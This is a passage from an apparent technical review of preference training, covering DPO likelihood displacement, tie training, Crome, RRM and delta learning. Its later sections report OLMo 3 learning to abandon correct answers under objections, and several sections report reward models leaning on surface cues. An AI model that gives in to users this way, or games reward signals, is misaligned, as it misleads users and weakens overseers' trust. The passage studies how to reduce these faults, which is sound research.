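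Crome did no better than the other methods on data like the training set, so an ordinary validation set would not have shown its advantage. It did better only on different data, as we would expect if the reward model had come to rely less on surface cues. The gains on RewardBench were mostly in safety and reasoning. In a second version of the experiment, with a reward model that scores each response separately, Crome did slightly worse than RRM on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%).

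The effect was smaller when the researchers used the reward models to choose the best of 32 responses to each prompt. On a set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time with Crome, 41.7% with RRM and 42.1% with the ordinary reward model.

The researchers also trained a reward model on causal pairs without tied pairs. It did worse on both benchmarks than every version that included ties. The best version on reWordBench used a different kind of tie, in which a language model rewrote the worse answer to match the better one in quality while keeping its original style. Near misses made by a language model therefore seem to need to be combined with pairs that show which differences do not matter.

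Results also depended on the model that wrote the edits. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy on reWordBench was 67.9%. That is still well above the ordinary reward model, but the gain was only about 60% as large. No experiment tested looser edits of the same qualities, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from keeping the two answers similar.

### How DPO can make the better response less likely

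Crome trains a reward model, which can give any score to any response, whereas a language model has to divide a fixed total of probability among all possible responses. If the preferred response becomes less likely, other responses must become more likely, and they may be worse.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred responses' probability during preference training. They report that Pal and colleagues had suggested earlier that year that it happens when the edit distance between the two responses in a pair is small. For example, DPO might go wrong on the pair "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, after weeks of protest" and "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1991, after weeks of protest".

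1. The identical words before the year cancel out. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that DPO therefore gives no direct help with these words, even if the model was unsure of some of them.
2. At the year, the update raises the score of 1989 relative to 1991. But if the network represents the two years in similar ways, a change that lowers the score of one will tend to lower the other as well.
3. After the year, the words are the same again, but the contexts differ. The update makes "after weeks of protest" more likely following 1989 and less likely following 1991. The network probably represents these contexts almost identically, so the two effects interfere with each other.
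4. The loss depends only on the gap between the replies. Suppose the log-probability of the better reply falls by 1 and that of the worse reply by 3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60, although the better reply is now only 37% as likely as before.

*TAB-PO* concerns structured output, where a few tokens contain the answer and the rest are mostly layout. The layout tokens dilute the training signal from the tokens that contain the answer.

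A simplified example shows where the lost probability can go. Suppose a network represents Yes as 1, No as −1 and Never as −2, and scores each word by multiplying its number by the network's internal state, also a single number. Training the network to prefer No to Never raises that state in proportion to the difference between their numbers, −1 − (−2) = 1. If the state rises by 1, the score of No falls by 1 and that of Never by 2, so the gap widens as intended, but the score of Yes rises by 1. Training also changes the words' own numbers, which does favor No, so the result depends on which effect is larger.

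Razin and colleagues observed this outcome in real models. They trained three models, one prompt at a time, to answer with a single word. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
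| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", as well as a variant of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "Yes" and "yeah", as well as variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", as well as variants of "sure" |

The preferred word lost probability in every case. This was harmless when the two words were opposites, because the probability moved to other ways of saying "yes", but harmful when the two words meant nearly the same thing.

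This distinction matters for near misses. No and Never are close in meaning, so the model has almost no intended difference to learn. The two replies about the Wall are close in wording, but one gives a false date. That difference makes them more like Yes and No, though these experiments don't show whether the lost probability would go to another correct reply or to another false date.

### Two refusals and a failed safety lesson

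Razin and colleagues also found harmful displacement in a more realistic setting. They wanted to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request. If only one was a refusal, they labeled it as the preferred response. Otherwise, they used another reward model to choose between the two.

After DPO, the share of unsafe requests refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Training therefore lowered the probability of one refusal and, because the two were so alike, often lowered the probability of the other as well. Breaking the ties at random led to similar results.

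To find the pairs responsible, the researchers developed a score called CHES, for centered hidden embedding similarity:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Before a network produces each token, it computes a hidden representation of the text so far. $H_w$ is the sum of these representations over the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the sum over the rejected one. A high score means the rejected response overlaps strongly with the preferred one, relative to the preferred response's overlap with itself.

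In tests with ordinary chat data, training on pairs with higher CHES scores caused larger falls in the preferred responses' probability, while training on pairs with low scores raised it. Edit distance did not predict the falls. This counts against Pal and colleagues' explanation, but the test probably included few pairs that were only a few tokens apart. The data came from UltraFeedback, where the two responses usually come from different models. In the sample that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured, the two responses shared only 18% of their words.

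If two responses are identical up to their last token, all the hidden representations in the CHES formula are the same and the score is exactly zero, so near misses are not the worst case by this measure. Pairs with a much longer rejected response tend to score higher, because the sum $H_l$ then has more terms. The researchers use a version that corrects for length when they filter data.

The refusal experiment is strong evidence against training on pairs in which both responses already have the intended feature and the label reflects something else, but weaker evidence against pairs that differ only in that feature. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful response tended to have lower CHES scores, and they are further apart in meaning.

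### Keeping the better response likely

The simplest fix is to add a term to the loss that rewards a higher probability for the preferred response, as in supervised fine-tuning. Pal and colleagues proposed a loss of this kind. In the refusal experiment, adding such a term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs worked better. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, refusals became more common than before training. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more.

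APO-zero addresses the same problem by treating the preferred and rejected responses separately. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO first raised the probability of preferred responses and later lowered it. On pairs made by revision, switching from DPO to APO-zero improved average accuracy by 4.6 points on one version of MixEval-Hard and 1.6 on the other. The choice of loss can therefore determine whether close pairs are worth making.

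Other fixes work on individual tokens. The method in *TAB-PO* adds training on tokens in the preferred response to which the model assigns too low a probability, including shared tokens that cancel in DPO. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), an editor corrects the passage where a model's reasoning went wrong, and training raises the probability of the correction without directly lowering that of the error. The paper describes how to use the same edits as DPO pairs but leaves a systematic comparison to future work.

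A trainer using near misses with DPO can check for displacement by tracking the log-probability of the preferred responses as well as the gap that the loss depends on. If that log-probability falls, the trainer should sample new responses to the same prompts. The model has lost nothing important if its responses now give the date the Wall came down as "late 1989", but if they give "1990", it has learned to avoid a particular false date without learning to be accurate.

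## Adding pairs that should be judged equal

The two replies in the near miss about the Berlin Wall are equally warm, so the pair can teach a learner that the year matters but not that warmth is irrelevant. Winston's program likewise learned that the top of an arch doesn't have to be a brick only after the teacher accepted an arch with a wedge on top. People can also learn that a difference doesn't matter from a same-kind pair, two cases in the same category that differ on the surface. The nearest equivalent in preference training is a tie between two equally good responses.

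### What people learn from two cases of the same kind

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published the best-known experiments on same-kind pairs in 1983. They gave people a problem about a doctor who must destroy a tumor with rays. A ray strong enough to do this would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Some people first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads, but most of them did not use the idea without a hint. Adding a statement of the principle or a diagram to the single story helped little. People who read two such stories and described how they were alike solved the problem more often, especially if they described weak forces converging on one point.

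Dedre Gentner and Laura Namy found a similar effect in four-year-olds in 1999. They taught children a made-up word for a bicycle and asked which of two other things had the same name. The choices were eyeglasses, which look a little like a bicycle, and a skateboard, which people also ride. Children who had seen only the bicycle tended to choose the eyeglasses, while those who had also seen a tricycle with the same name tended to choose the skateboard. Like the bicycle and the eyeglasses, a tricycle has round parts joined by a frame, so seeing it should have made children more likely to choose the eyeglasses if they were just counting shared surface features.

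These experiments compare two cases with one, so they don't show whether a second case from the same category teaches more than a case from a different category. There is a logical reason to expect it often does. If two members of a category differ in color, color can't be a requirement for membership. If a member and a nonmember differ in both color and shape, either difference could be the reason the nonmember is excluded, and only a near miss would show which.

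In 2009, Rubi Hammer and colleagues compared learning from same-category and different-category pairs, using objects with two relevant and two irrelevant features. They chose the pairs so that both kinds contained the same amount of information. Children aged six to nine and a half learned the categories from same-category pairs as well as older children and adults did, but only the older groups could also learn from different-category pairs.

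This seems to conflict with the museum study, in which six- to eight-year-olds learned about diagonal braces by comparing a strong building with a weak one. But the museum task involved one relevant difference, whose effect children could feel by wiggling the buildings, while Hammer's task required children to combine what they learned from several pairs. Young children may be able to learn from a single well-chosen contrast without being able to work out a rule from a series of them.

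In 2013 Kenneth Kurtz, Olga Boukrina and Gentner had people learn categories defined by relations. People who classified items two at a time did better than those who classified them one at a time, including on items from an unfamiliar domain. Some pairs came from the same category and others from different ones, so the result supports comparison in general but doesn't favor either kind of pair.

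Whether learners do better by looking for similarities or differences also depends on what they have to do later. In *Comparisons promote a tradeoff between generalization and individuation* (Ichien and Kan, 2025), 352 adults looked at 12 pairs of paintings, with both paintings in a pair by the same artist. For each pair, half the participants typed a similarity and the others typed a difference. After a minute of arithmetic, they took a surprise test in which they judged whether each of 24 new paintings was by one of the artists they had seen. People who had looked for similarities were right 68% of the time and people who had looked for differences 64%, where guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, people had to recognize the particular paintings they had seen, and those who had looked for differences did better.

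The gain of four percentage points is modest, and because both items in every pair were by the same artist, the experiment varied the instruction, not the kind of pair. Still, the result suggests that a same-kind pair works better if learners look for what the two cases share.

Ichien and Kan also discuss why earlier studies disagree about the two kinds of pair. They cite Higgins and Ross among those who found that the two teach different things. Studies of how to order examples suggest that same-category comparisons help most when the members look different, and different-category comparisons help most when the categories look alike. Both conditions hold for accuracy, since two accurate replies can differ in almost every visible respect, while an accurate and an inaccurate reply may differ by one digit. If the human results carry over, a set of pairs meant to teach accuracy should include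 both near misses and pairs of equally accurate replies.

### How a tie changes the weights

A trainer could create a tie by pairing the reply about the Wall, "November 1989, not 1991," with a longer, friendlier reply that gives the same date. Moya and colleagues call training on such pairs tie training. They add ties to an ordinary preference set, pick each tie's winner at random, and train on all the pairs with the unchanged DPO loss.

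Random labels can lower the weight on friendliness even though the friendlier reply wins half the time, because the two labels have effects of different sizes. In the weighted-sum model, the size of each update depends on the probability that the model assigns to the order opposite to the label. Suppose the model's scaled score for the friendlier reply is 2 points higher. If the label favors the friendlier reply, that probability is only 0.12, so the weight on friendliness rises a little. If the label favors the other reply, the probability is 0.88, and the weight falls by about seven times as much.

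With $d$ for the feature differences within the tie and $m = \beta\,v\cdot d$ for the scaled score gap, the average update over the two labels is

$$-\tfrac{\eta\beta}{2}\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{m}{2}\big)\,d .$$

The function $\tanh$ is zero when the gap is zero and otherwise has the same sign as the gap. The update therefore shrinks the gap until the model scores the two replies equally. At that point the average loss on the tie is 0.69, its lowest possible value, compared with 1.13 at a gap of 2. The weight on accuracy doesn't change, because the two replies are equally accurate.

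This works only if the labels are balanced. If the friendlier reply won 60% of the ties, the loss would be lowest at a gap of 0.41 in its favor, so training would preserve some preference for friendliness. Assigning labels at random doesn't guarantee balance, since 100 ties that differ in the same cue will split 55 to 45 or worse more than a third of the time. A trainer can avoid this by entering every tie twice, once with each reply as the winner.

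Children who saw a same-kind pair, the bicycle and the tricycle, seem to have learned what the two have in common. The weighted-sum model can't learn this from a tie, because whatever two replies have in common cancels out. A tie can teach it only what to ignore, so a model trained only on ties would not learn to prefer accurate replies. It would need near misses or other ordinary pairs to learn that.

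A DPO score is the shift in a response's log-probability since training began, so two replies score equally when training has not changed the model's relative preference between them. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) likewise derive that an ideal DPO model keeps the original ratio between the two probabilities on a tied pair. If a model already favored friendly replies before DPO, ties will discourage any further increase in that preference but will not remove it. A reward model has no such reference point, so ties train it to give the two replies the same score.

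### How many ties it takes

The three-pair example shows how much ties can change the weights. With raters who were right 55% of the time on every pair, the weights on the intended feature and the surface cue were 0.12 and 0.08, or 0.6 and 0.4 when scaled to add up to 1. We can now add ties with differences of (0, 1), where the two replies differ only in the surface cue, and apply the same straight-line formula to the mixture.

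| Ties as a share of all pairs | Intended weight | Surface weight | Reversed cue needed to mislead the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 times the intended difference |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 2.2 times |
| 25% | 0.64 | 0.18 | 3.5 times |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 7.5 times |

Without ties, the model ranked the worse reply higher on a new pair with differences of (1, −2), but with 10% ties it narrowly ranked the better one higher.

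The intended weight rises slightly, although ties don't act on it directly. The surface cue had accounted for part of the raters' choices, and as its weight shrinks, training on the ordinary pairs raises the intended weight to account for that part instead. Without the surface cue, the intended weight would be 0.67. In simulations with five intended and five surface features, Moya and colleagues also found that adding ties moved the weights on the intended features closer to the values that training would have given them without any surface features.

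Their theory also gives a limit on how much of the surface weight can remain. Let $q$ be the share of ties, $\lambda$ the average squared difference in the surface cue within ordinary pairs, and $\sigma^2$ the same average within ties. If all surface cues have the same $\lambda$ and the same $\sigma^2$, the remaining fraction is at most

$$\frac{(1-q)\,\lambda}{(1-q)\,\lambda + q\,\sigma^2}.$$

In the example, $\lambda$ is one third and $\sigma^2$ is 1, so the limit is one half when a quarter of the pairs are ties. The surface weight falls to 45% of its earlier value. Because the formula uses squared differences, doubling the contrast within each tie has the same effect as quadrupling the number of ties per ordinary pair. Ties with differences of (0, 2) would reduce the surface weight to 0.07 at the same 25% share of pairs. A trainer with a limited budget should therefore prefer ties whose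 replies differ a lot on the surface.

### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the small model that learned to choose hotels partly by street number and lobby size. They trained it on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with enough ties added to make up 30% of the combined set.

In an informative tie, two hotels were nearly equal in quality, but one had the most favorable value on every irrelevant detail and the other had the least favorable. The hotel with the favorable details and the hotel labeled better were both chosen at random. In an uninformative tie, the irrelevant details varied with quality as they did in the ordinary pairs, so two nearly equal hotels also had similar details. The table shows how often each trained model chose the better hotel.

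| Training pairs | Details favor the better hotel | Details carry no information | Details favor the worse hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties, 10% of them informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| With ties, 25% of them informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

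Informative ties raised accuracy by 22.5 points when the details favored the worse hotel, without lowering it when the details favored the better one. Uninformative ties added just as much training data but raised accuracy by only 12.7 points, so the remaining 10 points or so must come from the large contrast in irrelevant details.

The middle column is harder to explain, because the model scored lower when the details carried no information (82.9%) than when they favored the worse hotel (86.7%). If informative ties simply shrank the weight on every detail, the opposite should have happened. The lower score may arise because the ties always changed all the details together. The model could then learn to ignore their combined effect while still giving some details positive weights and others negative weights. Those weights would cancel when the details move together but add noise when they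 vary separately. If so, a trainer should vary length and warmth separately across ties, instead of always comparing a long, warm reply with a short, cold one.

The middle column also appears to contain an error. The 74.0% for ordinary training is lower than both of the figures it combines, 74.5% when the first hotel was better and 77.8% when the second was, so the true benefit of ties on this test may be slightly smaller than it appears in the table.

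A separate experiment varied the number of ties, with five training runs at each level. Accuracy with reversed details rose from 64.1% without ties to about 75.5% when ties made up a tenth of the data, and to 86.4% when they made up half. The first ties helped most, as in the three-pair example.

### Replies borrowed from other prompts

Making the hotel ties required a list of irrelevant details. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) avoided this by pairing the current prompt with two responses to other prompts. They labeled these "neutral pairs" as ties because neither response answers the current prompt. Crome, the method described earlier that edits one quality at a time, later used a similar idea.

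The method also adds pairs in which one response answers the current prompt and the other was written for a different prompt. The response that answers the prompt always wins, even if it lost its original comparison. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues could make eight such pairs and six neutral ones using two other examples in the data. They discarded half of the added pairs at random and, from the rest, kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was at least 0.2 from the correct value (1 for a win, 0.5 for a neutral pair). This expanded 700,000 preference pairs to 2.4 million.

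The researchers used the resulting reward model to choose preference pairs for DPO training of Gemma-2-9B. They also trained a version of the reward model without the neutral pairs.

| Reward model's training data | MT-Bench score out of 10 | Win rate on AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 7.27 | 33.5% | 2,416 characters |
| All added pairs | 8.31 | 52.5% | 1,723 characters |
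| All added pairs except neutral ones | 8.44 | 51.7% | 1,722 characters |

The added pairs helped a great deal, but the neutral ones made almost no difference, probably because the relevance pairs had already mostly balanced the data. The original winners were usually longer than the losers. In the relevance pairs, an original loser beats a borrowed winner as often as an original winner beats a borrowed loser, so length doesn't predict which response is better. Unlike ties, these pairs also teach the reward model to value relevance to the prompt.

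The method reduces accuracy in areas where the original data already worked well. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that surface cues affect mathematics and code less.

Neutral pairs also don't fit the theory behind tie training. If a trainer places an accurate and an inaccurate reply about the Wall under a request for a soup recipe and calls them a tie, the replies still differ in accuracy. In the weighted-sum model, this pair would push the weight on accuracy toward zero. A larger network could learn that accuracy matters only in a relevant answer, but it could then also learn that length matters only in a relevant answer, as with Crome's tied pairs.

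### Picking the most useful ties

A tie has no effect if the model already scores its two responses equally. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Selective Tie Learning* to choose ties from a large pool. They first train a model on ordinary pairs alone, then measure the gap between its scores for the two responses in each candidate tie. They keep the ties with the largest gaps, whichever response scored higher, and train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the chosen ties.

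They also developed a more computationally demanding rule that estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's overall reliance on surface cues. This rule accounts for the fact that a tie can instead increase that reliance. For example, ties could reduce the weight on length, and the ordinary pairs could then increase the weight on a related cue, such as the use of lists. In a simulation with a log-linear model, the estimates correctly predicted whether a tie would increase or reduce reliance 99.8% of the time. But the simple rule gave nearly the same results, and 100 ties chosen by it worked about as well as 300 chosen at random.

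The researchers tested both rules on two tasks with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The first was a new, harder version of the hotel task. On it, the model trained on ordinary pairs alone was right only 30.5% of the time when the irrelevant details favored the worse hotel. In the second task, a safe response always beat an unsafe one, but the researchers had added small blue diamond emojis to the text, usually more to the safe response. They made each tie by changing only surface features of a winning response, for example by removing all its diamonds. The table compares random selection with the simple rule, averaged over three training runs.

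| Test | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, details favor the worse one | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, details carry no information | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| More emojis on the unsafe response | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Emojis carry no information | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

On the hotel task, a selected quarter of the ties gave most of the benefit of the full pool. The gain from selection was smaller on the emoji task. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, showed a similar pattern. With the hotel details reversed, it was right 12.7% of the time without ties, 27.2% with 500 random ties and 62.6% with 500 selected ones. But this test used only one training run, and accuracy did not rise steadily as the researchers added ties.

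Adding all 2,000 ties reduced accuracy on emoji pairs like those in the training set from 96.1% to 92.6%. We would expect this if the model can't always tell which response is safe, because emojis are a useful clue in pairs like these and a model that ignores them loses that clue. So a slight drop in accuracy on data where the surface cue still works isn't, on its own, a good reason to reject ties.

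Ties also seem to work better when they are part of the original training set than when they are added later. The researchers tried taking a model already trained on ordinary pairs and continuing its training with the ties added. With all 2,000 ties, this gave 80.2% on reversed hotel details, compared with 95.3% when the model saw both kinds of pair together from the start. The average squared score gap between hotels of equal quality rose from 27.4 before the ties were added to 32.8 afterward, while it was only 0.48 in the models trained on both together.

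These accuracy figures measure whether DPO raised the better response's log-probability by more than the worse one's, not which response the model would write. If Llama already tended to use emojis before training, it could score well and still use them.

Selecting ties by score gap could also favor mislabeled pairs in ordinary preference data. A model may score two supposedly equal responses very differently because it relies on a surface cue, or because one response really is better and the label "tie" is wrong. Such mislabeling couldn't happen in the hotel and emoji experiments, where the researchers knew that each tie was equal because they had changed only irrelevant details. With real replies, a trainer would need to recheck the selected ties before using them.

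### Who decides that two replies are equal

Annotators already judge some pairs of responses to be equally good, but developers often discard these ties. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, who dropped pairs with similar responses before DPO. Moya and colleagues suggest making new ties by rewriting a response in a different style, length or format while keeping its content.

Small mistakes in these judgments do little harm if they are unrelated to the surface cue. Suppose the two replies in each tie differ by 0.3 on the intended feature, and the longer reply is better half the time. If a quarter of the pairs are ties, the weights in the three-pair example are 0.63 and 0.19, almost the same as with perfect ties. The hotel experiment used near-ties of this kind. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, near-ties also reduced the surface weights, provided the replies differed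 far more in surface features than in intended ones.

A judge with a consistent bias is a more serious problem. An annotator who likes warmth may call two replies equal when the warmer one is slightly less accurate. Training on that tie makes the model score the replies equally, so it learns the annotator's trade-off, in which extra warmth makes up for lower accuracy. The table shows the effect in the three-pair example if warmth is the surface cue and a quarter of the data is pairs that annotators found hard to separate.

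| Pairs added | Weight on accuracy | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| True ties, balanced labels | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| False ties, in which one unit of warmth hides half a unit of inaccuracy | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Equally accurate replies, with the warmer one marked as better 55% of the time | 0.55 | 0.73 |

False ties lose most of the benefit but do no harm in this example. The result is worse in the last row, where a trainer asks biased annotators to choose between equally accurate replies and keeps their choices. If annotators can barely tell two replies apart, balancing the labels is safer than trusting a slight preference.

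Experiments by Chen and colleagues offer some evidence about the effect of labeling a winner in close pairs. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic measure of translation quality. They paired the best translation with the worst as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. Adding the tied pairs to the clear ones made translations worse after DPO at nearly every setting, and a similar experiment on summaries gave the same result. The tied pairs also kept the model closer to its starting point.

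This is a reason to be careful about adding close pairs. It doesn't test tie training, because the labels weren't balanced and the researchers didn't test the models with a surface cue reversed. When Chen and colleagues changed the loss to treat ties as a separate outcome, adding ties no longer reduced performance. Ties also made up half of their translation data, while in the hotel experiment a tenth was enough for about half of the improvement.

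The evidence for tie training itself comes from experiments with invented hotels and inserted emojis, on models with at most 4 billion parameters. Neither paper tested it on agreement with the user or on the length of ordinary chat replies, where the intended feature is much harder to separate from the surface cue. Crome's results, which also involved training on ties, are the closest to a test on realistic text.

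### Ties compared with misleading cues

A trainer who knows which cue is misleading the model can instead add pairs in which the worse reply has more of that cue, like the attractive but inaccurate reply about the Wall. These pairs push the model toward penalizing the cue, whereas ties only push it toward ignoring the cue.

In the three-pair example, misleading pairs lower the surface weight faster than ties do. If a quarter of the data consists of pairs with differences of (1, −1), and raters are right 55% of the time on these as well, the intended weight rises to 0.71 and the surface weight falls to exactly zero. The same share of ties leaves a surface weight of 0.18. But if misleading pairs make up half the data, the surface weight becomes −0.13, and the model scores replies higher when they have less of the cue. Ties can't push the weight below zero, even if they make up all the data.

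A reversed-cue test can't detect this overshoot, because a model biased against long replies will do well whenever the longer reply is worse. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore also reports accuracy on pairs where the cue carries no information, since a bias in either direction causes mistakes on them. A trainer who uses misleading pairs needs such a test to know when to stop adding them.

Unlike misleading pairs, ties can in principle weaken cues that nobody has listed, as long as the tied replies differ in them. If a language model makes the ties by rewriting replies in many styles but always agrees with the user, the ties won't reduce a preference for agreement. Neither hotel experiment tested whether ties weaken unlisted cues, because the researchers built all their ties from known irrelevant details.

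## Balancing, sourcing and ordering the whole set

A set of preference pairs can teach a model something that no single pair shows. In the weighted-sum model, small updates in the same direction add up. If the better reply is one hundredth of a unit warmer in every pair, warmth initially gains as much weight as it would if one pair in a hundred differed by a full unit. A person reading the pairs would never notice a difference that small. Anyone who builds a set therefore also has to decide who writes the responses, how to balance the surface cues and how to order the pairs.

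### Learning from the gap between two models

In almost half of the DPO data for OLMo 3, a large model wrote every preferred response and a much smaller one wrote every rejected response. The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that a model can learn from responses no better than its own, as long as one response in each pair is better than the other. The "delta" is this difference in quality.

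Their simplest test used the number of bold section headers in a response as a stand-in for quality. The table shows how many headers a small Llama model wrote per response after different kinds of training.

| Training | Headers in preferred response | Headers in rejected response | Headers the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
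| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training a model to imitate responses with three headers lowered the number of headers it wrote, but training it to prefer three headers to two raised the number to 81, with nearly every word a new header. The model had learned to write more headers, and the pairs set no upper limit. Going beyond the examples is useful if the paired responses differ in correctness, but not if they differ in length.

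Geng and colleagues then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model, raising its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Qwen 2.5 3B, which had about the same average as the model's starting average, wrote the preferred responses, and a version half its size wrote the rejected ones. Tülu 3 had reached 63.0 from the same starting point, using responses from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments. GPT-4o preferred the smaller model's response in about a fifth of Geng and colleagues' pairs, but relabeling the pairs with GPT-4o's choices gave no better result (62.9).

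Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, performance improved as the average quality gap between preferred and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Two combinations made the model worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred responses, and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Both the preferred and the rejected responses became less likely during training in these cases. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is especially harmful when even the rejected responses are much better than the model's own.

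They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely a classifier's weights point in the ideal direction, with 1 for a perfect match. The student, the classifier in training, starts at $\alpha_0$, and two teachers at $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ supply the preferred and rejected labels. With enough features and a suitable amount of training, the student very probably improves if

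$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 E.$$

Here $E$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with errors the student already makes. For a student at 0.8 and teachers at 0.6 and 0.4, the left side is 0.072, so $E$ must be below 0.09. Unrelated errors hardly overlap when there are many features, so most pairs of teachers meet the condition, but it can fail if the better teacher shares the student's errors. The theorem also guarantees only better overall accuracy, which can rise while a particular behavior gets worse.

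*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further training to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the developers' reasoning model worse. When the developers used the same kind of text as the preferred response and paired it with reasoning from Qwen3 0.6B, DPO raised the model's average on ten benchmarks from 70.1 to 72.7. They also found a length bias in the preference data for their chat model, and to encourage shorter answers they limited the difference in length between the two responses to 100 tokens. This limit controls length but not the other cues that distinguish the two models that wrote the responses.

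### A habit that no pair contains

OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers 12% of the time before the DPO stage and 32% after it, and the increase seems to have come mainly from the pairs with fixed writers. Blank and colleagues measured this with 1,000 factual questions and 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?", that didn't name another answer. When they trained the model on each half of the data separately, it gave in 38% of the time after the pairs with fixed writers and 21% after the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

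They then had other models write new responses to the same prompts. The table shows some of the results. Before DPO, the student gave in 12.5% of the time.

| Wrote the preferred responses | Wrote the rejected responses | How often the writers themselves gave in | How often the student then gave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | 0.6% |
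| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.9%, 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2%, 44.9% | 5.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7%, 5.3% | 6.6% |

The ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in is a better predictor of how much of the habit a student learns than the preferred writer's rate alone. The logarithm of this ratio accounted for 76% of the variation between students. OLMo-2-7B gave in far more often than Qwen3-32B, but students trained to prefer its responses learned less of the habit. Blank and colleagues derive the log-ratio measure from the DPO loss. If one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, the score that best fits the labels is the logarithm of how much more likely the first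 model is than the second to write a given response. Training therefore pushes the student toward whatever distinguishes the first writer from the second, and this can affect conversations unlike any in the data.

The last two rows of the table don't fit this explanation, because the student moved in the opposite direction from the ratio. A simpler rule is that preferring the larger model's responses makes a student give in more. This fits those rows but not the two OLMo 2 rows. Each rule gets the direction right in 14 of the 16 sets with fixed writers. The habit may therefore depend partly on something else that larger models have in common.

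Checking the pairs for visible agreement would have been falsely reassuring. Blank and colleagues had another language model rate every pair, and it rated 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's view. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time. Judging by these figures, training on the data should have made the model less willing to accept false claims.

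Filtering the pairs didn't reduce the habit either. The researchers ranked pairs by how closely the difference between the two responses matched the internal change DPO had produced in the model, then removed the top 60,000. They also used a second method to find the 25,000 pairs most likely to teach the habit, but a student trained on them gave in at most 3 percentage points more often than one trained on a random 25,000. The signal that teaches the habit seems to be spread thinly over the whole set.

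Changing the loss didn't solve the problem. Six alternatives to DPO, including APO-zero, produced rates at least as high, whereas imitating the preferred responses alone gave 21%. The source of the responses mattered more. The official DPO data for Tülu 3, which came from a pool of models and a judge, lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. Replacing those responses with new ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, for the same prompts, raised the rate to 27%.

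Reversing the labels did not solve the problem. The resulting student switched only 0.6% of the time when an objection offered no alternative, but 82% of the time when it named a specific wrong answer. Its accuracy on the full set of questions also fell from 56% to 39%, partly because its answers were so wordy that many hit the length limit. The original OLMo 3 switched about 97% of the time when the objection named a wrong answer, both before and after DPO, so the rise from 12% to 32% applies only to objections that offer no alternative.

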